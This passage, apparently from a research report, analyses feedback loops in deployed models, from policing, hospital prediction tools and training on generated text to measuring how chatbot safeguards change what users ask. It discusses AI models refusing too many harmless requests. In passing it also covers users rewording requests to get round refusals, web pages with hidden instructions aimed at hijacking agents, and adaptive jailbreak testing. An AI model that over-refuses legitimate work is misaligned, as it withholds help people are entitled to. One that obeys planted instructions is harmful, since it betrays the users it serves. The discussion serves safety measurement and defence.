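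Finally, YouTube altered its recommender after critics accused it of radicalising people, and the bot study tested the altered version, so its result may mean that the critics were wrong or that the changes worked. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild the old YouTube to find out. If a platform adopted the penalties on induced preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tried in simulation, and they worked, the same ambiguity would arise.

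### What carries over to chatbots and agents

The finding most likely to carry over to chatbots is that people act on what they believe about a system. Chatbots also have thumbs-up buttons, and many users know that companies train on conversations. Someone who believes that a word like "suicide" will make the chatbot suggest a crisis line can avoid the word as easily as a listener can withhold a like. The effect could be stronger than in Cen's experiment, because the stakes are higher and the chatbot replies immediately.

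The example of X's feed suggests that developers could underestimate the effect of adding a safeguard if they measure it by turning the safeguard off. Users who have learned from refusals to reword their requests or use another product may keep doing so after the refusals stop, so their behavior would change little during the test.

When YouTube stops recommending a video, most viewers never learn that they missed it, so they have nothing to retry. A user who is refused an answer knows that the system withheld something and can try again. YouTube's 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how refusal training would change the number of dangerous requests. A chatbot that stopped making risky suggestions unprompted but still answered direct questions would be a closer equivalent to demoting a video.

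Most chatbot use is also private. A ban on a Reddit forum takes away an audience and a community, which may be much of what its members came for. A person who asks a chatbot for a forbidden image loses neither by switching to another model, so displacement may be easier. Privacy also affects coded language, because a misspelt tag works only if other users can recognise it, which gives moderators a chance to learn it, while a disguised request to a chatbot has to make sense only to the model. People share successful wordings on public forums, but outside researchers can't follow what people then do in private conversations as they could follow posts on Reddit. Grok's image generation on X was an exception because it posted the results publicly, which is partly why outsiders could count them.

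Third-party creators matter least for an ordinary chatbot, which writes its own answers. No outside author gains views from how the chatbot phrases a reply, so the slow change in supply that Clementson describes has no direct counterpart. But agents that search the web or shop for their users choose among pages that other people wrote, and the owners of those pages gain if an agent picks theirs. Some pages already contain hidden instructions meant to hijack agents that read them. If developers train agents to ignore the current wordings, the people who write such pages have a reason to invent new ones, just as Instagram's users had a reason to misspell their tags.

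## How retraining on a system's own records distorts rare cases

Each version of Chaney's simulated recommender learned from choices that earlier versions had influenced, and treated the effects of that influence as evidence of people's tastes. Any developer who retrains a system on records of its own use runs a similar risk. The risk is greater for rare cases, because a small change in the records can remove most of the examples. The records can also overrepresent a rare case if the system searches for it.

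### How a safeguard can use up its own training data

Suppose a chatbot logs a million conversations a month, and one in 1,000 contains a certain edge case. The developer trains the model on those 1,000 examples, which reduces the case to one in 10,000 conversations. The next month's logs contain only 100 examples. If the developer trains each new model on the latest six months of logs, the number of examples falls from 6,000 to 600 within half a year.

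Having fewer recorded cases affects unusual variants most. If 1% of these cases involve a complication, such as a user who mixes two languages, a set of 1,000 cases will include about ten with that complication. A set of 100 will include one on average and has a 37% chance of including none.

A decline in skill also becomes harder to notice. Suppose one model mishandles 5% of cases and its successor mishandles 10%. With 1,000 logged cases from each, the developer would almost certainly see the difference. With 100 from each, the expected error counts are 5 and 10, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

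Fybish and Susnjak describe a general version of this process, the "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions based on a model shrink some groups' share of the training data. In extreme cases, a group disappears from the data. They did not measure whether having fewer examples makes responses worse. That step is an inference, and it depends on how the developer trains. A model trained from its predecessor's parameters may keep an old skill for some time, and DAgger guards against the problem by keeping every earlier example. The danger is greatest when a developer trains each model from scratch on only recent logs. If the skill did decay, people might discover that the safeguard had weakened and start making the requests again. The logs would then fill with new examples, but only after the model had begun to fail.

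### Police records that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol, so the software influences the records it later learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop with a model based on drawing balls from an urn.

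One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball from an urn, red for A or black for B, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The balls represent crime records, and an area's share of the balls is its chance of getting the next patrol. Nobody records crimes in the area the officer doesn't visit.

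If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols depends only on luck and the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every possible split is equally likely. The split hardly moves from its starting value if the urn begins with hundreds of balls. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the officer will keep going to A about 62% of the time, and nobody will ever be able to tell from the records that the two areas have the same amount of crime.

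Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead approaches 100%. When the areas have equal numbers of balls, B supplies 11 of every 21 new records, or 52%. Once B has 60% of the balls, it supplies 62% of new records. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of the old ones, so its overall share keeps growing.

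The proof concerns the eventual outcome, which could take a very long time to reach. If a large urn starts with equal numbers of records for A and B, and their crime rates are 10% and 11%, A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting number before B received 90% of patrols. The loop runs faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the system forgets old records, because new ones then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing each day. After 1,000 simulated days, an area with 57% of the crime in a pair was getting practically all the patrols.

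The correction discounts a recorded crime more heavily the more likely the officer was to be in that area. Suppose an officer patrols area A on 90% of days and area B on the rest, and finds a crime on a tenth of visits to either. In 1,000 days the officer records about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction randomly discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves about nine from each. Weighting the records instead would achieve the same balance without discarding data, since 90 divided by 0.9 and 10 divided by 0.1 are both 100.

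Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula would give the Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. They also simulated years of patrols using PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. Its allocations varied wildly from run to run. When the researchers applied the correction, filtering the records before PredPol used them, the allocations stayed around the correct share, though they were still noisy.

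These results assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime, so the correction might not work. Weighting also can't recover information about an area that officers never visit, because that area has no records to weight.

An AI developer faces the same problem when staff review some kinds of conversation more than others. If they read half of all conversations about chemistry and 1% of those about cooking, and find ten dangerous requests in each, the true totals are probably about 20 for chemistry and 1,000 for cooking. A model retrained on the raw findings would treat the two kinds of request as equally common.

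### Medical predictions that prevent their own outcome

Hospitals use models to warn doctors that a patient may deteriorate. If the doctors act on the warning and the patient recovers, the records contain a high-risk prediction followed by a good outcome, which looks like a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the pressure never drops, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

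Retraining can then remove a correct warning. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of this kind of shock for 100 patients, and treatment prevents half of the 40 cases that would otherwise occur. A model retrained on the results predicts a 20% risk for similar patients. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, they stop treating such patients, and the rate of shock returns to 40 in every 100. The next retraining restores the warning, and the cycle repeats, much like the forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1 in the theory of performative prediction.

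*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls retraining a system on its own records "naive updating". It shows that a hospital's results can get worse even if its methods for fitting models improve, because a better method fits the misleading records more closely.

Real hospital data hint at the same effect. In *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), researchers at King's College Hospital in London tested how well age and haemoglobin each predicted death within 24 hours. Age was a fairly strong predictor, but haemoglobin, which is low in patients who are bleeding, did no better than chance. The researchers think this is because doctors can treat anaemia but not age. A model trained on such records might learn to pick out patients whom nobody can save and overlook those whom prompt treatment would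 help. However, the comparison was deliberately simple and does not prove that treatment caused the difference.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used real intensive-care records to simulate the effects of retraining. They measured accuracy partly by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). In one simulation, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. A single retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. *Specificity*, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

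Prevented deaths may explain only part of this decline. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated safe, and it changed those patients' outcomes from survival to death. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, a model that flagged 90% of those deaths and had a specificity of 44% would lead to about 4.5 prevented deaths and four additional deaths from neglect. Deaths among patients who looked safe could be particularly misleading training data for the next model.

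One model can also distort the records used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of 1,074 deaths in the data for a later model, the tool prevented between 18 and 185, depending on how often doctors acted on it successfully. The later model, which nobody had used yet, then learned to treat some dangerous signs as harmless. In the published version of the study, the later model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

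Damage to a real system may be milder. Since 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often they changed what happened to a patient, and used the results to simulate retraining. A simulation in which alerts prevented 10% of the predicted outcomes came closest to the real system. Each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

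Colacci and colleagues suggest removing from the training data any patient who triggered an alert but did not deteriorate, since treatment may have saved that patient. This also removes every patient whose alert was a false alarm. In the sepsis example, 20 of the 100 flagged patients went into shock. Removing the other 80 would leave only patients who went into shock, so a developer would need other data to avoid exaggerating the risk.

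*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes retraining only on a *holdout* group, patients for whom doctors do not use the model's score. The hospital has to create this group deliberately. It cannot use patients whom doctors left untreated after seeing their scores, since the doctors probably had reasons to think those patients were safe. For rare outcomes, a small holdout provides little data. If 10% of patients in the sepsis example are at high risk, a holdout of 100 patients would contain about ten of them, and only about four would go into shock.

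Withholding a useful warning may also be unethical, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) argue in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They instead estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and add them back:

share of alerts that were right = (bad outcomes after alerts + bad outcomes prevented) / alerts

In the sepsis example, this gives (20 + 20)/100, or 40%, which was the model's original prediction. In their simulations, this approach recovered the model's true accuracy even when the uncorrected figures were badly wrong. But it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others can bias that estimate.

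A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model looks wrong because it is saving lives. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did, but neither showed that patients benefited. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the group with alerts died, compared with 8.6% in the group without.

Chatbots that refer people to crisis services could create similar records. If a referral helps a user and they never mention suicide again, a developer who judges the detector's warning by what happened next might label it a false alarm. A detector trained on that label would be less likely to trigger a referral for the next person who wrote something similar.

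### When an accurate prediction does harm

The opposite happens when doctors use a prediction to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

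In this hypothetical example, the model seems to improve even though fewer patients survive. Suppose the two groups are the same size and that, with treatment, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast ones survive for six months. If the fast group goes untreated, its survival drops to 30%, and overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the groups' outcomes are now further apart and the model ranks patients correctly more often.

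A rise in the AUC can also be good news, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple case:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
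| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. A higher AUC means the gap between the groups has widened, so either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other has got worse. The table applies only if the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. These conditions often won't hold in practice, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomised trials that give the model to some caregivers and not others.

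The AUC measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual frequencies, would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Its predictions can stay correct only if the model changed nobody's treatment, or changed treatment only where doing so made no difference to the outcome.

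Recalibrating a harmful model can increase the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, retraining lowers the prediction for similar patients to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but no one could learn this from the records, because none of these patients received it.

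A chatbot's strict refusals can similarly produce records that make the strictness look justified, if people with harmless questions give up while others keep rewording theirs.

### Losing rare content by training on generated text

Language models create another feedback loop because their output can become training data for later models. According to ACP Internist, an editorial published with the hospital study compared the two problems. But the hospital records describe real patients whose outcomes had changed, while generated text may describe events that never happened.

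According to Hardt, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and others found that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose parts of the original range of content or degenerate in other ways, which researchers call *model collapse*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and others replied that real data can keep repeated training stable, whether developers add fresh data or accumulate it over time.

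A simplified example shows why rare content is the most likely to disappear. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 documents, one of which covers a rare topic, and then writes 10,000 new documents with the topics in the same proportions on average. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents covers the rare topic. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, the topic is lost permanently. Repeating the process raises the chance of loss to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A topic that starts with 100 documents has less than a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

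If a tenth of each training set is fresh human writing, the topic may still vanish for a round or two, but the human writing eventually brings it back. On average, each round closes a tenth of the gap between the topic's share in the training data and its share in human writing. This is the same rule as in Hardt's video platform example, with human writing as the stable signal.

If the developer instead keeps all the old documents and adds each new batch, the original document on the topic never disappears. Each batch is also a smaller part of the total than the last, so the topic's share changes less and less. The share may still settle at the wrong level, as the division of patrols does in the urn model when the two areas have equal crime.

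In 2026, Hardt analyzed repeated training on mixtures of real and generated text. The analysis gives conditions under which the first model's influence disappears and shows how keeping old generated text affects how quickly this happens.

Adding real data during retraining preserves examples of an edge case only if the data contain them. When a safeguard deters people from making a dangerous request, new human conversations with the chatbot rarely include it, so adding them would not restore the missing examples. The developer would need human conversations from before the safeguard, or a fixed bank of rare cases.

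### How much real users' prompts change

Developers who train on old conversations face a further problem if people's requests change for any reason. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how much this matters in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using English prompts from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT-style conversations that Kireyev also used. They created 192 settings in which a model trained on one set of prompts had to answer another. The two sets differed in period (between April 2023 and May 2024), user group (such as early, light users and late, heavy ones), or place.

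In each setting, GPT-4o judged whether a model trained on the mismatched prompts or one trained on data that matched the test gave the better answer. The similarity score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differed | Settings | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons the mismatched model lost | Comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
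| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum report that the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a model can lose a comparison with an answer that is only slightly worse.

Performance fell much less across time periods than across users or places, although it did get worse as the time between training and testing grew. The design may be part of the reason, because both models in the time settings trained on prompts from the earlier months, while in the other settings they trained on separate groups. The size of the shift also doesn't explain the results by itself. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the performance losses across user groups were twice as large. Some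 heavy users repeatedly sent nearly identical prompts, so the matched model may have trained on close copies of its test prompts.

The study does not show that any model caused these shifts. WildChat's conversations come from several OpenAI models, and the researchers did not compare similar people who had used different models. Newcomers, new uses and growing experience with chatbots could have changed the prompts over time. In a small sample, later prompts were longer and had more detailed formatting instructions, perhaps because users had learned what the models could do, or perhaps because the users were different. The differences between places are not evidence of change, since people in Paris and California may have written different prompts from the start.

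The prompts were also ordinary requests, so the results don't measure how well models handle dangerous ones. They do suggest that developers should be careful about which users supply the training data. If refusals drive away some groups more than others, the next model may serve the people who left worse, which would give them less reason to return.

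## Measuring the change and designing for it

The WildChat study could not show whether OpenAI's models had changed people's prompts. A developer with live users can find out whether a model has changed what people ask, but counting edge cases before and after a release is not enough.

### Why a before-and-after count misleads

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe a system's data as a mixture of two parts:

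data at time t = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × Pₜ

The distribution map D(θ) gives the part that depends on the model. Pₜ is the part that would arrive whatever the developer deployed, and α is Pₜ's share of the total.

Suppose α is one half and prevalence is 0.15% in both parts in March. In April the developer releases a stricter model, which lowers prevalence in the first part to 0.12%. The same month, a news story raises prevalence in the second part to 0.21%. Overall prevalence in April is 0.165%. It would have been 0.18% under the old model, so the stricter model prevented one in 12 cases. But someone who only saw overall prevalence rise from 0.15% could wrongly conclude that the stricter model attracted dangerous requests.

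New users, revised labels and displacement can distort the comparison too. More detailed statistics may not help. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that no single measure fully describes a change in data, and that two changes with similar statistics may need different remedies.

### A randomised comparison

The most reliable way to measure the change is to run the old and new models at the same time and assign users to one or the other at random. News and user growth then affect both groups equally, so the difference between them is due to the model. Each person should keep the same model for weeks, because people take time to learn how a system responds and change their habits.

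One fixed classifier should label both groups' conversations. It should read only what the user wrote, since a model that often mentions a crisis line could otherwise make its own conversations look like crises. The developer should also group attempts into intents, and keep everyone in the denominator, including those who leave. An invented four-week trial illustrates why:

| | Old model | New model |
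|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| Users who made the dangerous request | 405 | 324 |
| Attempts | 486 | 583 |
| Bad responses | 49 | 29 |
| Users who stopped using the product | 27,000 | 29,700 |

Attempts rose by 20%, although 20% fewer people made them. The failure rate per attempt halved from 10% to 5%, but bad responses fell by only 40% because there were more attempts.

The last row suggests that fewer users may have made the request because more of them left. The new model lost 2,700 more users than the old one. If 3% of those 2,700 would have made the request later in the trial, their departure explains the whole drop of 81. The developer therefore needs to follow people who leave, for example by surveying a random sample from each group about what they use now. Those who left in anger may not reply, so even a good survey would leave some doubt.

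### How many users it takes

A common rule for comparing two groups of equal size is

users per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the prevalence and d is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that large, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a prevalence of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a 20% change is 0.03 percentage points. The rule gives about 270,000 users per group.

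Detecting a 20% change in how often a rare case arises takes about 400 cases in each group, however rare the case is, so rarer cases require more users. Detecting a 5% change takes 16 times as many cases.

| Share of users with the edge case | Users per group for a 20% change | Users per group for a 5% change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 270,000 | 4.3 million |
| 0.01% | 4 million | 64 million |
| One in a million | 400 million | 6.4 billion |

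A company with a billion users can easily run the trial in the top row, but one with 100,000 users could detect only changes of about 46% or more.

Classifier errors further increase the number of users needed. The detector from the discussion of crisis referrals catches 80% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. If the true share in crisis falls by 20%, from 0.125% to 0.10%, the share flagged falls by only 13%, from 0.15% to 0.13%. Detecting that drop takes about 600,000 users per group. A longer trial can help, because more people will experience the edge case at least once. If 0.45% did so over two months, 89,000 users per group would be enough to detect a 20% change with a perfect classifier.

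### Where randomisation breaks down

A small trial of a stricter chatbot can underestimate how many attempts to get round it will follow the full release, because users can influence each other. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) warn in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that changing a prediction for one person can have different consequences from deploying a new model to everyone. If only 1% of users get the stricter chatbot, few people will bother to publish ways round it. Once everyone has it, somebody probably will, and a single post could help thousands.

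Developers can reduce this problem by assigning whole communities, such as schools or countries, to one model, although wordings that spread worldwide would still reach both groups. This design requires more users, because people in the same community tend to behave alike and each additional user provides less information. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each community and ρ is the correlation between its members. With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.001, the trial needs about twice as many users.

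The design does not work for very rare events, because no company can recruit 400 million users per group to study a request that one person in a million makes. A company could instead study a more common request that people treat similarly, but it would have to assume that the most dangerous users respond in the same way.

Withholding a safeguard can also harm people. In the invented trial, the old model gave 20 more bad responses than the new one. If these encouraged suicide, it would be hard to justify giving people the old model just to measure prevalence. Randomisation is easier to defend when nobody knows which version is better. No study has established, for instance, whether chatbots should keep recommending a crisis line after a user declines. A developer who must release a model gradually for technical reasons could also choose the first recipients at random, which wouldn't delay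 the safeguard for the group as a whole.

### Staggered releases and successive retrainings

If a developer releases a model in one country before another, the second country can be used to estimate what would have happened without the release. Suppose prevalence rises from 0.150% to 0.165% in the first country and from 0.150% to 0.180% in the second. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of −0.015 percentage points. This assumes that prevalence would otherwise have risen equally in both countries, so a scandal or school holiday in only one of them could bias the estimate.

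Another approach uses the sequence of retrained models. In Hardt's model of retraining, the strength of the feedback is

b = (1 + δ) × (second change in the model) / (first change in the model)

where δ is the penalty for large predictions. In the strictness example, there was no penalty and retraining produced settings of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.222. The second change was a tenth of the first, so b is 0.1. The developer can then calculate where retraining will settle without running it any further. Because the loss is also known in that example, the developer can find the optimum of 0.125 as well. If some kinds of input provoke stronger reactions than others, the same ratio gives a separate estimate for each.

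The formula works only if nothing else changes. Suppose news raises the underlying prevalence from 0.20 to 0.21 between the two retrainings. The third setting is then 0.232 instead of 0.222, and the estimate of b rises to 0.6. If the underlying prevalence falls to 0.19, the estimate becomes −0.4, and the developer would wrongly conclude that strictness deters requests. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the environment or people's response varies over time. Random errors in the data also matter more as the setting stabilizes over successive retrainings, because the formula then divides one tiny change by another.

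### Learning from recorded predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose training a second model to predict how people respond to the first. It takes a person's characteristics and the deployed model's prediction about them, and predicts what happens next. If it learns the effect of the prediction correctly, the developer can enter a new model's predictions and estimate their consequences before release.

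The difficulty is that most systems always give the same prediction for the same inputs. If a bank charges every applicant with a certain history the same high rate, its records can't show whether the history or the rate caused the defaults. The researchers identify three situations in which the records can separate the two:

- The predictions vary at random, so similar people get different ones. Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts relied on variation of this kind.
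- The deployed model is more complicated than the real relationship between people's characteristics and outcomes. The predictions then vary in ways that those characteristics can't explain. This requires the prediction to have a simple, additive effect.
- The system makes a discrete decision, such as refusing every message with a risk score above 0.10. Messages scoring 0.099 and 0.101 are nearly alike, so a difference in what their senders do next is probably due to the refusal. Far from the cut-off, the estimate needs the further assumption that the decision affects everyone equally.

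They tested the idea on census data with artificial feedback added. Including the earlier predictions made the second model worse when none of the conditions held. When any one of them held, the second model performed about as well as one trained on data from the new deployment, and even a little randomness was enough to achieve this.

The method assumes that people don't influence each other and that the model doesn't change which inputs arrive. Training for edge cases often does change the inputs, and that change is what the developer wants to measure. The method is better suited to narrower questions, such as how likely a person is to retry after a refusal. It also needs records of what the deployed model predicted, which few public datasets include.

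### A test for drift caused by the model

The methods described so far estimate the size of an effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for detecting whether there is one. The test, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides one feature of the data, such as an applicant's income, into bands and approves applicants in alternate bands. After every 1,000 cases, it switches which bands it approves. If approvals encourage similar people to apply, applications should become more common in the approved bands and shift when those bands change. Drift from other causes should not follow the switches.

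In simulations, the test usually detected strong feedback, even when the data were also drifting for other reasons. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set its threshold at 1%. One standard drift detector was more sensitive in some settings but could not identify the cause. Another, which detects rising error rates, missed the feedback every time, because a self-fulfilling loop can make a model more accurate.

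CheckerBoard would be a poor choice for most safeguards, because a chatbot would have to answer some dangerous requests and refuse some harmless ones on schedule. The test also works badly once retraining has settled, because the data have stopped changing. It also failed on credit card records in which 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, close to the 0.15% prevalence in the sample-size example. The test compares batches of 100 cases, and at a rate of 0.172% only about one batch in six would contain any fraud.

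### A browser experiment on Google search

Outsiders can sometimes run a randomised experiment without the company's help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged search results before people saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Repeating a search gave the same arrangement, so participants could not see both versions. Over five months, 85 people made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

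The top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped with the second. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its rankings only by clicks could find support for several different orders, which is close to performative stability.

The experiment assumes that one search doesn't affect the next. To make this plausible, the researchers kept the changes small and ignored data from each person's first four days. The European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because people noticed the results getting worse.

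That assumption would fail for refusals, since a refused user may immediately reword the request. An extension for chatbots would therefore have to assign people, rather than messages, to each condition. It could test different wordings of a refusal without removing the safeguard. With users' consent, it could also record whether they went to another chatbot, which a developer cannot see in its logs. But a panel of 85 people would usually contain nobody with an edge case that affects 0.15% of users.

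### Keeping and weighting rare cases

Besides examples saved from before a safeguard, a fixed bank of rare cases can include ones that developers write for situations they have seldom or never recorded. In July 2026, OpenAI generated spoken prompts from its safety policies to test its GPT-Live voice models on rare or hard-to-sample situations. Developers could use the same approach to build a training bank.

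A bank of cases goes out of date as people invent new wordings, and storing real crisis conversations creates a privacy risk. If the same bank supplies both training and test cases, good scores may reflect familiarity with the cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns of this for its tests of hidden instructions aimed at agents. The tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they do not measure how well the model handles new attacks. A developer can reduce the problem by reserving some cases for testing, adding new ones regularly, and reporting scores on the old and new cases separately.

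Developers must also decide how much each case should count. Suppose a bank of cases contains 1,000 mild ones that each do one unit of harm if mishandled, and ten severe ones that each do 500. Weighting by frequency gives the severe cases 1% of the total, while weighting by harm gives them 83%. If deterrence later reduces the severe cases to one, harm weights based on current traffic would cut their share to 33%, even though they may be rare only because the safeguard works. The developer could avoid this by keeping the weights from before the safeguard was introduced.

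Giving a handful of examples heavy weights makes a model depend on them and makes it more likely to refuse too much. If missing a dangerous request counts as 100 times worse than refusing a harmless one, a filter should refuse any message with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Near that cut-off, it would refuse about 99 harmless messages for each dangerous one.

Severity is also a matter of judgement. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to rate the severity of bad responses from 0 to 7. Newer models came closer to experts' ratings than older ones did.

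### Choosing strictness and preparing for workarounds

Before choosing how strict a model should be, a developer can estimate how people will respond to different settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can find a good model without trying each version on the public. Otherwise the developer has to estimate the map from samples, and errors in the estimate carry over into the choice of model.

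Developers can collect those samples by giving random groups of users slightly different settings. Some agents already make this fairly easy. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has put the rules for when a computer-using agent must ask for confirmation in the model's instructions instead of training in a single policy. A developer could therefore give each group different rules without training a separate model for each.

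In their work on recorded predictions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually, because estimates become less reliable far from the settings that produced the data. But small changes probably have small effects, and detecting a 5% change at a prevalence of 0.15% takes millions of users. In the strictness example, modelling people's response made a large difference only when they reacted strongly. The effort is therefore most worthwhile for requests where people have a strong reason to persist.

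The estimate also needs updating. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining can converge despite a stronger response when part of the data doesn't depend on the model. If that part is always at least half of the data, the response can be twice as strong as the original theorem allows. But the best setting then changes with outside events, and retraining can track it only if it changes slowly.

Developers can also train on the workarounds that a new safeguard is likely to provoke, such as misspellings, indirect questions and requests spread over several messages. Simulated users can help generate these. OpenAI tests its models in conversations where a simulated user responds to the model's replies, and its newer jailbreak test uses attackers who probe, adapt and escalate. But simulated attackers may miss tactics that real people discover, and training against many workarounds can make a model treat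 innocent questions as harmful.

Real conversations can fill some of the gaps. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Worsening mood is probably a weak signal of successful workarounds, because people who get the forbidden answer have no reason to be upset.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 reports include parts of this approach. The GPT-5.4 card gives results for a set of difficult cases alongside estimates for ordinary traffic, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, before counting the effect of other safeguards. It repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. Checking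 both guards against a model that looks safe because it refuses everything.

OpenAI also checks some of its forecasts after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while tests on difficult cases were right in seven. Across all 20 types for GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They also note that the method may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns.

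Because these estimates combine prevalence with the failure rate, they don't show why the harassment figure fell from about 47 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model may have improved, users may have requested harassing content less often, or OpenAI's revised categories may have lowered the figure. Errors in grading can also look like changes in behaviour. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's lower score on a hate test to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

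OpenAI could separate the prevalence of edge cases from the model's failures on them by running one fixed classifier on the user messages in the samples it already collects and publishing the share that contain each kind of request. This would take little extra work, but readers might mistake a rise for a safety failure, which gives companies a reason not to publish the figures. It would also be a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one. No developer's 2026 system card appears to include a randomised comparison of how often edge cases arise under two models.
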